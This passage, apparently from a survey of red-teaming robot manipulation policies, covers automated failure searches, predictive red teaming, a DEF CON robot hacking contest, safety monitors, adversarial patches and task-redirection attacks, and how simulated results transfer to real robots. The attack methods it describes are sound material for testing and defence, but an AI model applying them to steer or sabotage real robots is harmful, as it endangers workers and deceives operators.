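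None of these papers documents an attack on a working robot outside a laboratory, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. An arm that misses boxes because of a label designed to fool its policy looks like an arm with a dirty lens, and an operator has little reason to publish either case. To tell the two apart afterwards, an investigator needs the camera images from the failed picks to replay them through the policy with the label painted out.

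## Red-team exercises and automated searches for failures

In red teaming, people or programs act as opponents of the system and search for its failures. A red team tries whatever might make one robot fail, from a forged network message to a table that is too high, whereas patch research tries one kind of attack on several models.

A red team chooses each new test case based on how the policy handled earlier ones. A fixed benchmark such as LIBERO cannot replace this, because it gives every policy the same cases and developers know them in advance. However, a test programme also needs a benchmark to compare versions of a policy, because policies that went through different searches have no common score.

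The team first chooses which factors to vary and generates cases. It then ranks the cases by expected damage, confirms the worst ones, and writes reports that others can use to reproduce each failure.

### Choosing the factors

LIBERO-Plus is a good starting list of factors to test. Fei and colleagues vary object layout, camera position, starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise. They split these seven factors into 21 subtypes and built 10,030 test tasks from them. The effect of a factor depends heavily on the policy. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are both VLAs that normally score above 95%, but with noisy images OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 76.7% of rollouts and UniVLA in 25.3%.

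Factors also need testing in pairs. Let $s_0$ be the success rate without changes, $s_i$ and $s_j$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{ij}$ the rate with both. If the two changes acted independently, we would have

$$s_{ij} = \frac{s_i\, s_j}{s_0}.$$

OpenVLA-OFT has a success rate of 59.7% with a shifted camera and 85.8% with different lighting. If the two effects were independent, its success rate with both changes would be about 53%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this model and found that the actual rates were consistently lower than independence would predict. They report a covariance, whose sign depends on this same comparison. A policy that passes every single-factor test may therefore still fail when the lighting and camera position change together.

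Two quick tests should come before any longer search because they show which inputs the policy uses. The first is to send an empty instruction, which hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Object suite but caused a large drop in success on the Long suite. The second is to replace one camera's image with a black frame. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts when the outside view was black, so a red team that changes only that view would miss some of the ways such policies can fail.

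No benchmark covers everything that happens at a particular site. In the warehouse arm example, late-shift workers may know that some boxes arrive damp, that shiny tape reflects the ceiling lights, or that a passing forklift has a flashing beacon.

### Predicting failures from edited images

Trying every condition on a real robot takes a long time. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried to predict the damage from images alone, in a method called RoboART. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe these steps:

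1. An image generator edits photographs from the start of normal episodes to match a written request, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the mat. It produces four versions of each photograph.
2. A vision-language model, which can compare images and answer questions about them, acts as a critic. It picks the version that best fits the request, and the program discards the photograph if none fits.
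3. The program runs the policy on the edited image and reads out its embedding, a list of numbers that the policy computes from its inputs on the way to an action.
4. The program measures how far this embedding lies from the embeddings of normal training images.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies.

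For an edited observation $o$ and a normal one $o_i$ with embeddings $\phi(o)$ and $\phi(o_i)$, the distance is

$$d(o, o_i) = 1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}.$$

The distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The anomaly score $s(o)$ is the average distance to the nearest 5 or 10 normal images. To set the threshold $\tau$, the program scores $n$ held-out normal images. $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)R \rceil$-th smallest of these scores, where $R$ is the policy's success rate under normal conditions. This rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate.

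Suppose that a policy normally succeeds 70% of the time and that there are nine held-back images. Then $(9+1)\times 0.7 = 7$, so the threshold is the seventh smallest score. The numbers here are invented:

| Images | Scores | Above 0.10 | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, held back | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, **0.10**, 0.13, 0.17 | 2 of 9 | (sets the threshold) |
| Person near the table | 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 | 3 of 10 | 70% |
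| Table raised | 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21, 0.22, 0.26 | 8 of 10 | 20% |

When a new normal image is ranked with the nine others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has a 3 in 10 chance of landing above the threshold, the same as the policy's normal failure rate.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on a real arm with two diffusion policies, which produce actions by removing noise in small steps. Both policies grasped objects about 65% of the time under normal conditions. The twelve altered conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person close to the table and a different table height. The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times per condition, for more than 500 trials in total.

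The results are hard to guess. Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. RoboART ranked the conditions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 for the two policies (1 is a perfect ranking). Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other.

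Majumdar and colleagues consider errors of this size roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That seems right for the first policy but generous for the second. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 20 trials is off by about 9 percentage points on average, so the second policy's error of 0.19 is about twice what chance would explain. When the team gave the detector about 20 real photographs of each altered condition instead of 100 edited ones, the error for the first policy rose from 0.10 to 0.20. The smaller sample adds some noise, but probably not enough to double the error, so the original 0.10 may have been partly luck.

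The method also has more fundamental limits. It uses only images from the start of an episode, before the arm has moved, so it does not test closed-loop behaviour. It also uses novelty as a proxy for failure. An unfamiliar wall colour can shift the embedding without affecting the grasp, while a box of twice the usual weight might cause a failure that the detector misses because the box looks the same. The threshold controls how many normal images the detector flags, but it does not guarantee that the robot fails on those images or that its success rate falls as novelty rises when conditions change. The edits are also imperfect. Changing the lighting leaves the shadows as they were, and an added object may have different shapes in the overhead and wrist images.

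RoboART is therefore best suited to deciding which conditions to try first on the real robot. It also predicts only task success, so it can't show whether a policy that grasps equally well with a person beside the table keeps its distance from that person.

### Targeted data collection

A ranking of conditions also shows where new demonstrations might help most. Majumdar and colleagues took the three conditions in which one policy was predicted to perform worst: blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. They collected about 100 demonstrations in each, roughly an hour of data per condition, and trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data. Success rates in these conditions rose by a factor of 2 to 7. They also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under the other light and background colours, for which the team had collected no new demonstrations.

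Such factors look impressive partly because the starting rates were low. A sevenfold increase from 10% gives 70%. The experiment also lacks a comparison with three hours of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it shows that the extra data helped, but not how much of the benefit came from choosing the right conditions.

Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful trajectories covering many kinds of change. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a shifted camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. More examples alone are evidently not enough to fix some weaknesses. The same generator also produced both the training data and the test, which probably inflates the results.

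### Searching for bad shapes

With a simulator, a program can run the policy on each candidate case and use the result to choose the next one. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the shapes of objects. The program selects a few "handle" points on the surface of a digital object, such as a plug, and moves them while other points stay fixed. A deformation model bends the rest of the surface smoothly. The policy then tries its task on many such shapes. The program keeps the shapes on which the policy succeeds least often, moves a random subset of their handle points, and repeats the process.

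Either people or a vision-language model chose the handle points. The table lists the relative fall in success in per cent, so a policy that went from 96% to 25% would have a fall of 74%:

| Task | Points chosen by the model | Points chosen by people | Small changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping household objects | 76.3 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9 | 98.9 | 44.7 |
| Inserting a plug, policy without vision | 67.4 | 74.0 | 60.9 |
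| Inserting a plug, policy with 3D scans | 77.7 | 71.7 | 43.4 |

The last column gives results when the average distance the points may move is limited, using the model's points for grasping and people's points elsewhere. It is the most relevant column for a factory, where parts vary slightly from one supplier to the next. For grasping, most of the fall did not depend on the search procedure. Random deformations of randomly chosen points caused a fall of 63.3%, compared with 76.3% for the full method.

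Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed some of the shapes. In 40 physical trials per shape, insertion success fell from 90% with the ordinary plug to 22.5% with one altered plug and 55% with another. The corresponding rates for the altered plugs in simulation were 25% and 45%. Grasping success fell from 80% to 30% when a mustard bottle was altered and from 90% to 35% when a screwdriver was altered, with 20 trials for each altered object.

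Further training on the altered plugs brought the two policies' success rates on them back to 90% and 82.5% on the real arm. In simulation, one policy's success rate with the ordinary plug fell from 96% to 87.5%, although Goel and colleagues describe performance with that plug as preserved. Each policy was also tested on the same altered shape it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a third shape.

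### Searching for dangerous placements

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched directly for harm. Their program adds a single object to a LIBERO scene, such as something fragile or sharp, and leaves the instruction unchanged. From normal rollouts, it works out where the gripper travels, where it closes and where it moves back and forth, and puts the object in one of those places. It then runs the policy and moves the object towards a critical point $x^*$ on the gripper's path:

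$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\|x^* - p_k\|}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the object's position after $k$ moves and $\alpha$ is the step, normally one centimetre. For a collision, $x^*$ is the point where the gripper came closest to the object. For an unwanted grasp, $x^*$ is the nearest point where the gripper closed. The search ends when the chosen violation occurs. It does not require access to the model's weights.

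The search triggered the violation within ten moves in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5, with four other VLAs in between. More capable policies tended to have higher violation rates. OpenVLA-OFT's was 90.5%, probably in part because it reliably reaches the hazard's location, while OpenVLA often doesn't.

These rates cover several attempts per scene, because the program adjusts the scene and tries again after each safe run. Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished scenes and ran each policy on them again. π0.5 committed the violation in 59.3% of these single attempts, which is the better estimate of how reproducible the findings are. The rate was already 57.0% before any adjustment, so nearly all the effect for this policy came from choosing a sensible starting position for the object. Across all the models, the adjustments added about 10 percentage points.

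In tests on real arms running π0 and π0.5, researchers placed a knife on the target object and cups along the gripper's path. The arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of attempts (ten per task). A careful person would move the knife first, but the policies had probably never practised that step. These failures reflect missing judgement more than poor control.

The recorded failures can also be used to train a monitor. Zhang and colleagues built one that reads π0's internal features and stops the arm when the risk seems high. On tasks not in its training data, the monitor reduced violations from 98.3% to 46.7% but lowered normal task success by 10 percentage points.

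### Varying the instruction

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, used GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, to write instructions for a robot. They gave the model an image of the scene and a short task name, and asked for varied requests that the robot should be able to carry out. Their program generated five sets of instructions and tested the robot on the most varied one. It could then include failed instructions as examples in the next prompt, so that later rounds concentrated on similar wording.

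These are the success rates in per cent:

| Policy and simulator | Benchmark's wording | Generated wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser, CALVIN | 90 | 53 |
| 3D-Diffuser, RLBench | 79 | 3 |
| OpenVLA, picking up a can | 76 | 30.8 |

3D-Diffuser is a much smaller policy than OpenVLA. Its collapse in RLBench probably reflects its training on template sentences. OpenVLA's result is close to its score for changed wording in LIBERO-Plus.

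Many of the failures involved ordinary language. 3D-Diffuser never opened the drawer when asked to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself". OpenVLA failed to pick up the can when told to "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in OpenVLA's failures, so a list of forbidden phrases would not help much.

People still need to read the generated instructions, because some may not match their tasks. One of the hardest instructions in the published table, "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", appears under a task called "push into drawer". If that label is correct, a robot that followed the instruction exactly would be counted as failing. Checking a sample of such cases by hand would show how much of the measured drop is genuine.

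The same work includes a few rollouts in which robots behaved unsafely after harmless instructions. After Karnik and colleagues told a robot to "Avoid placing objects near the edge of the table", at least one object fell. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such failures occur. They show that filtering out dangerous requests is insufficient, because a robot can still move unsafely after a safe request.

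### A human exercise: DEF CON 34

The largest public exercise of 2026 with human attackers seems to have been the one at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas from 6 to 9 August. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams break into prepared systems and score by solving set challenges. VicOne (2026), a security company owned by Trend Micro, announced challenges in six areas:

- instructions that manipulate the robot's language model
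- tampered policies that change how the robot does a task
- misleading images
- weak cloud services and programming interfaces
- the protocols that robot components use to communicate
- the chain of checks that should keep false firmware off the robot

Teams attacked digital twins, or simulated copies, of two small robots: the Reachy Mini Lite and the LeKiwi, a mobile robot with an arm. The rules allowed up to 80 teams, and each worked through a programming interface in its own isolated environment, so no attack could move a real machine. According to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026), both robots were also available at the event for hands-on work. CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* page lists the contest as RoboHack AI CTF and names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as organisers of the community behind it.

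VicOne (2026) counted 25 solves by 16 teams. Participants solved every core challenge at least once except an advanced one that combined cryptography with firmware flaws. The company says it is also using failed attempts to refine the attack scenarios in a free extension for Nvidia's robot simulator, so that developers can repeat the attacks on their own robot models.

The published findings give totals but not the number of attempts or the time per solve, so they give little idea of how hard the attacks were. The organisers of such a contest also build in the weaknesses, so a solve shows that people can find and use that kind of flaw, but not that robots in service have it. VicOne sells security testing for robots, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that they need it. Operators would probably find the list of areas and the format most useful. A company could copy the format with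 a twin of its own robot and a few outside testers.

### What people and programs each find

The automated searches described here change an image, a shape, an object's position or a sentence, so they would not reveal that the warehouse workstation accepts unsigned updates, or that an attacker could use them to replace the policy file. People can connect flaws in different parts of the system and recognise a dangerous outcome even if nobody wrote a rule for it.

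People are less reliable at predicting which ordinary conditions will cause problems for a policy. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, a policy struggled with a slightly different table height, although one might have expected it to cope because the training data varied the objects' positions on the table. A program can test hundreds of such conditions without relying on intuition, and repeat the tests after every model update.

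The shape experiments come closest to a direct comparison between people and the model. People chose better handle points for the drawer and the model chose better ones for grasping, although a program did the searching in both cases. A sensible division of labour is for people to define the harm and the factors, a program to search within them, and people to then check the recordings for things the program did not count.

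### Confirming and reporting a failure

The team should rerun each finding with new random seeds and a matched control, as with the worst labels in the warehouse test. The frozen scenes in *RedVLA* illustrate why. The team should then undo the changes one at a time to find the smallest case that still fails. Findings that involve people or forbidden zones take priority over those that only result in a dropped box, even if the former occur less often.

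For the warehouse arm, a report might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version number, checksum of the weights, random seeds |
| Scene | Table 3 centimetres higher, overhead lamp off; scene file and first image from each camera |
| Instruction | Exact text as the policy received it |
| Harm | Gripper crosses into the workers' side |
| Result | 11 of 40 new rollouts |
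| Controls | Neither change: 0 of 40; raised table only: 1 of 40; lamp off only: 0 of 40 |
| Search | 600 simulated cases across 12 factors; four distinct failures |
| Real robot | 3 of 10 runs, with the dummy in place and the scanner only logging |

The checksum matters because an update can change a policy overnight. Without the checksum, nobody could tell whether the failure had gone away or the team had made a mistake. The control rows show that the problem lies in the combination. How many physical runs are enough is a separate question from how to record them.

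### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a robot fails only if six factors each fall within a particular tenth of their range. The failing cases then make up a millionth of all combinations, and 10,000 random cases would miss them all with a probability of

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

A guided search works better when results worsen gradually as it approaches the failing region, because a failure that begins abruptly gives the search no earlier decline to follow.

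The result also depends on choices made in setting up the test. The drawer policy lost 61.9% of its success with the model's handle points and 98.9% with points chosen by people. A team that had tried only the model's points would have considered the policy far more robust. Karnik and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which can find only failures for which the language model writes an instruction.

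A team can partly measure what its search misses by testing it on a policy with a known fault. For example, it could train a backdoor into a copy of the policy, so that the arm freezes when a red mug is in view, and give the copy to colleagues who don't know about the mug. If their search misses the fault, a clean result for the real policy deserves little confidence. Finding it shows only that they can find faults of that kind, so the team should plant several faults with different triggers and effects.

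## How far simulated results hold on real robots

Simulation can mispredict how the real robot will fail in two ways. Some attacks work only in simulation. An adversarial patch may depend on exact pixel colours that no printer reproduces, so retraining the policy against it fixes a problem the real robot doesn't have. Simulation can also miss real weaknesses that it cannot represent. If every simulated box is rigid, no number of runs will show that the gripper crushes damp cardboard. A few physical trials of the attacks found in simulation are enough to expose those that work only there, but they won't reveal weaknesses the simulator missed.

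*Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a research workshop report, traces both errors to the simulation gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on a real robot. It also says simulated faults are unlikely to occur in the field. This looks too pessimistic for attacks on learned policies, because most attacks researchers have tried on hardware caused failures.

### Where the gap comes from

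*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes errors in the physics, in the sensor data and its timing, in the choice of scenes, and in the definition of success. Each type of error has its own remedy, so a tester needs to know which one is present. The errors also distort the results in different directions.

The effect of rendering depends on whether the policy was trained on simulated or real images. Simulated images often lack glare, motion blur and dirt on the lens, so simulated tests miss failures in a policy that was also trained in the simulator. A policy trained on real images may fail in simulated scenes that it would handle in reality, because the rendered images are unfamiliar. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) built a simulated copy of their robot's workplace and tuned the lighting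 until their policies performed as well as possible. That makes sense for estimating ordinary performance, but in a search for failures in bad light it would remove some of those failures. In tests with adversarial patches, rendering mostly adds false failures, because a pasted pattern keeps its exact colours in any light.

Delay is easy to overlook because common simulators remove it. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) reports that LIBERO pauses the simulated world while the policy computes, and *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports the same of RoboTwin, the simulator in which Yang and colleagues optimised their textured ball. How much this matters depends on what the real robot does while it waits. *Homeward* (2026), which presents a method for coping with moved cameras, tested a delay of 0.25 seconds, about the same as the end-to-end delay of Gemini Robotics.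 When the robot held still during the delay, success with that method changed by at most 3.3 points in the drifting-camera tests. When the robot kept moving and acted on the delayed images, unmodified policies lost 15 to 48 points because each new chunk of actions repeated motion the arm had already carried out.

A simulator that pauses while the model computes therefore hides failures caused by delay. It can also change how policies rank, since a large, slow model isn't penalized for its delay. The remedy is to measure the delay on the real hardware, as *Reflex* (2026) does, and convert it into simulator steps. At 20 control steps per second, 100 milliseconds is 0.1 × 20 = 2 steps. In *VLALagBench* (2026), the simulated robot either holds still for those steps, like a real robot that waits for the model, or continues its previous chunk of actions, like one that doesn't wait.

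Errors in simulated contact and friction tend to hide the failures that hurt people or break things. Fan and colleagues found that their simulator smooths short, hard impacts. *Physical AI* describes a simulated insertion that counts as a success because the part reaches the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Contact errors don't always spoil a comparison, though. Goel and colleagues' simulator ranked their two altered plugs correctly and was off by at most 10 points.

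People are probably the hardest part to simulate. Many test scenes contain none, and a scripted figure won't reach for a box that the arm is already holding. Simulated tests therefore miss some failures, and they can also rank policies in the wrong order. A fast policy may outperform a cautious one in an empty work cell but be the worse choice beside a busy walkway. Objects that bend, spill or tear cause a milder version of the same problem.

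### Attacks tried in simulation and on hardware

The most detailed paired results come from Yang and colleagues, who repeated five of their simulated tasks on a real two-armed robot with a printed copy of the ball. The table gives the average percentage success rate across those five tasks, and the simulator figures come from the tidy scenes.

| Policy | Where | Without ball | With ball | Share of successes lost |
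|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | Simulation | 58.0 | 26.6 | 54% |
| RDT | Real robot | 43.2 | 17.6 | 59% |
| π0 | Simulation | 75.8 | 37.2 | 51% |
| π0 | Real robot | 60.2 | 28.4 | 53% |

Yang and colleagues report a "transfer rate" of 81% to 82%. This is the drop in success rate on the real robot divided by the drop in simulation, both in percentage points, although one sentence of the paper presents it as the drop itself. The drop is smaller on the real robot mainly because the policies succeeded less often there even without the ball. As a proportion of the success rate without the ball, the drop was at least as large on the real robot as in simulation.

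The simulated and real results agree almost too consistently. In all ten combinations of task and policy, the fall on real robots was between 79% and 84% of the fall in simulation. Even with 100 attempts per condition, chance would typically move each ratio by 13 to 25 points. The paper doesn't give the number of real attempts, so the table is decent evidence that the ball works on hardware but poor evidence for any particular transfer rate.

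*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different team than the 2024 patches. The attacker sees only the first few images of a rollout and computes one fixed patch from them. When the attacker had 40 images, OpenVLA failed in 72% to 90% of simulated LIBERO rollouts, depending on the suite. The team reports that the attack also significantly reduced success on physical robots.

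Steering a robot to a chosen task is harder than making it fail. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, developed a method that readjusts the attacker's image pattern after each round of complete rollouts. They report that it redirects robots both in simulation and on real hardware. Their simulated experiments also show that an attack that looks strong on recorded images may fail once the robot moves, even in simulation. In one scene, three image changes optimised on recorded images produced actions closer to the attacker's chosen ones on those images than the new method did. When the robot ran, the new method succeeded, but all three image changes failed because they led the robot to places that the recording didn't cover.

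Other experiments go in the opposite direction, from real images to a simulated test, which helps isolate the effect of appearance because the physics stays the same. When Lu and colleagues made their patch with a model trained on real recordings instead of simulated ones, it kept about 63% of its effect on OpenVLA-OFT. Han and colleagues' query-based patch still caused failures in 79.3% of rollouts, keeping about 86% of its advantage over an ordinary picture. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports that patches imitating a robot arm have roughly three times the effect of earlier methods in this kind of test. It attributes this to an arm looking much the same in real and simulated images, which fits the arm-like patterns in the 2024 patches.

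These results suggest that a strong simulated patch will usually have some effect on a real robot, and often a large one. They probably overstate how often, because teams have less reason to publish when a printed patch fails. There is much less evidence on how often simulation misses weaknesses in real robots, because studies that print only the best simulated attacks cannot find those that exist only on the hardware.

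### Matched simulators

One way to narrow the gap is to build a simulator that copies a particular workplace. SIMPLER set the pattern in 2024. According to Badithela and colleagues, SIMPLER fitted the simulated motion to measurements of the real robot and used image editing to reduce the visual differences. The simulator then ranked VLAs in the same order as real trials. *PolaRiS* (2025) turns a user's scans of the real room, robot and objects into a simulated scene.

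Such work usually reports two numbers. The Pearson correlation $r$ shows how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how badly the simulator confuses the order of $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}.$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator reverses the order of policies $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 30% of the time on real robots and the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. Neither $r$ nor the MMRV detects a constant bias. A simulator that halves every success rate has a perfect $r$ of 1 and MMRV of 0, but would be useless for deciding whether a robot meets a limit.

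*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested policies on soft toys and rope at successive stages of training. In one case, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and was lower at 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. In other cases, simulated success rates followed the real trend but differed in value, which the paper attributes to remaining differences in appearance and physics and to having only 16 to 27 episodes per version. A matched simulator is therefore good for choosing which version of a policy to try on the robot, but worse for predicting how often it will fail.

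### Learned video simulators

A learned simulator replaces the physics engine with a video model. The model uses the current camera images and the robot's planned movements to generate the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats. Learned simulators appeal to red teams because testers can add a hazard to the scene in seconds with an image editor, without modelling its shape and weight.

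Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built a simulator on Google's video model Veo 2 and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. It plays out eight-second episodes, whereas RoboART judges only the first image. The simulator ranked eight versions of the policy well but underestimated their success rates. They also compared four kinds of change for the best version. The simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though this is not very firm with so few conditions, and the MMRV was 0.06.

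Choromanski and colleagues then searched for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes. On the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot closed it with scissors still inside. Both behaviours occurred again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. This is the best argument for the method, since testing the first scene with a real hand would be unsafe. But the examples are selected, and the paper doesn't report how many dangerous behaviours seen in simulation failed to recur, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The simulator also has trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere.

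Later papers report closer agreement between simulated and real results. *PlayWorld* (2026) reaches a correlation of 0.88 and broadly reproduces the mix of failure types, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. *ProWorld* (2026) reaches 0.95 with three policies on four tasks. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), supervising the video model with state data raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. The highest correlation, 0.983 with an MMRV of 0.002, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six policies over 540 runs. However, that simulator received the policy's action sequence along with the first image, so it predicted whether given movements would succeed. It did not predict which movements the policy would choose, and a patch alters that choice.

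The direction of the errors matters more to a tester than their size. The Veo-based simulator was too pessimistic, but several others are too optimistic, which is more dangerous. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models showed failed grasps as completed tasks. It cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a robot. This bias is not surprising, because video models are trained mostly on footage of hands and grippers succeeding.

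An adversarial patch that has no effect in a simulator built on Veo may still work on the real robot, because Veo compresses images before it processes them, and a fine printed pattern may be lost in compression and reconstruction. The DeepMind tests covered cloths, soft toys and household objects, but not adversarial patterns.

### Correcting simulated success with a few real trials

Instead of improving the simulator, a tester can measure its error and subtract it. Badithela and colleagues do this with paired trials, in which the policy runs once on the real robot and again in a simulated copy of the same scene. Let $Y_i$ be the real outcome in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further simulated runs, the estimate of real success is

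$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right).$$

The average score over many simulated runs has little random error but contains the simulator's bias. Adding the average difference between robot and simulation scores, measured on scenes run in both, removes that bias. In one experiment, a diffusion policy scored 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in simulation on these paired scenes, a difference of 0.058. Its mean score in the additional simulations was 0.174, so the corrected estimate is 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232.

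If all scenes are random draws from the same population, this estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is. The simulator's quality affects only the precision. With very many simulated runs, the variance of $\hat\mu$ is $\sigma_{Y-f}^2/n$, where $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences, compared with $\sigma_Y^2/n$ for real trials alone. The correction therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do.

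A weight $\lambda$ on the simulated outcomes improves on this:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \lambda f_i\right).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the simulated parts cancel on average, so the estimate stays unbiased. As $N$ grows, its variance approaches

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right),$$

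where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the simulated outcomes and $r$ is the correlation between paired outcomes. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives $\lambda^\star = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$. Inserting this value leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\lambda^\star}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\right).$$

At $r = 0.7$ the factor is 0.51, so 51 paired trials give as precise an estimate as 100 real trials without a simulator. With a limited number of simulated runs, $r^2$ becomes $r^2N/(N+n)$, so ten simulated runs per real run give most of the benefit.

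The experiments of Badithela and colleagues show how much depends on $r$:

| Policy | $r$ | Variance of real outcomes | Variance of differences | Variance left without a weight | Variance left with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 52% | 51% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 65% | 65% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 207% | 100% |

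In the last row, the unweighted correction would double the variance. The best weight is close to zero, which amounts to ignoring the simulator.

In practice, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by only 20% to 25% in the two cases with a useful correlation. This is probably mainly because Badithela and colleagues compute bounds that hold for small samples without further assumptions, and this caution reduces the gain. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a weighted form and also trains a model to predict the real outcome from the simulated outcome and features of the scene, which can raise the correlation. But the weight must also be estimated from data, and with few pairs this can make the result look more precise than it is.

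This formula needs the correlation between individual paired outcomes for a single policy. The video simulators' correlations should not be used in it, because a value such as 0.95 across policies describes average success rates. If a policy succeeds half the time in every scene, then even with a perfect simulator each pair is two independent coin tosses, so $r$ is zero and the simulator saves no real trials. Badithela and colleagues reduced this noise for the diffusion policy by averaging five real attempts per object, so its 60 "pairs" took 300 real attempts.

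### Why the correlation may not hold under attack

A simulator's results can correlate usefully with real results in one set of scenes and not at all in another. For π0, $r$ fell from 0.59 to −0.05 when Badithela and colleagues left out a single starting position, which was difficult both in simulation and in reality and had produced most of the agreement. The policy nearly always succeeded from the three easier positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the few failures. A strong attack can cause the same problem by making almost every run fail, which leaves hardly any variation to predict.

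An attack also changes why the robot fails. Under normal conditions, paired simulated and real outcomes may agree because an object that is awkward to handle in simulation is also awkward in reality. When an adversarial patch is present, the outcome depends on printed colours, glare and the camera's processing, which a simulator may reproduce badly even if it models shapes very well. The search for patches adds to the mismatch because it keeps the patterns with the lowest simulated success, and some of these score low only because of simulator errors. The real robot will therefore tend to succeed more often in the worst simulated cases than it did in simulation, and tests under normal conditions cannot show how much more often.

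Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Without the ball, π0's success rate was 15.6 points lower on the real robot than in simulation. Subtracting that difference from its simulated success rate with the ball, 37.2%, predicts a real rate of 21.6%, but the measured rate was 28.4%. For RDT, the predicted rate is 11.8% and the measured rate was 17.6%. This correction would have exaggerated the attack's effect by about 7 points for π0 and 6 for RDT, but the comparison covers only two policies on one robot with one object.

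The paired trials therefore have to include the attack. For the warehouse arm, this means printing the label, sticking it on real boxes and drawing the box positions at random from the same range as in the simulated runs. Pairs with a bare box can correct only the baseline. If the team picks the most alarming simulated scenes for its real trials rather than random ones, it may well confirm a danger, but it can't use those trials to estimate how often the danger occurs.

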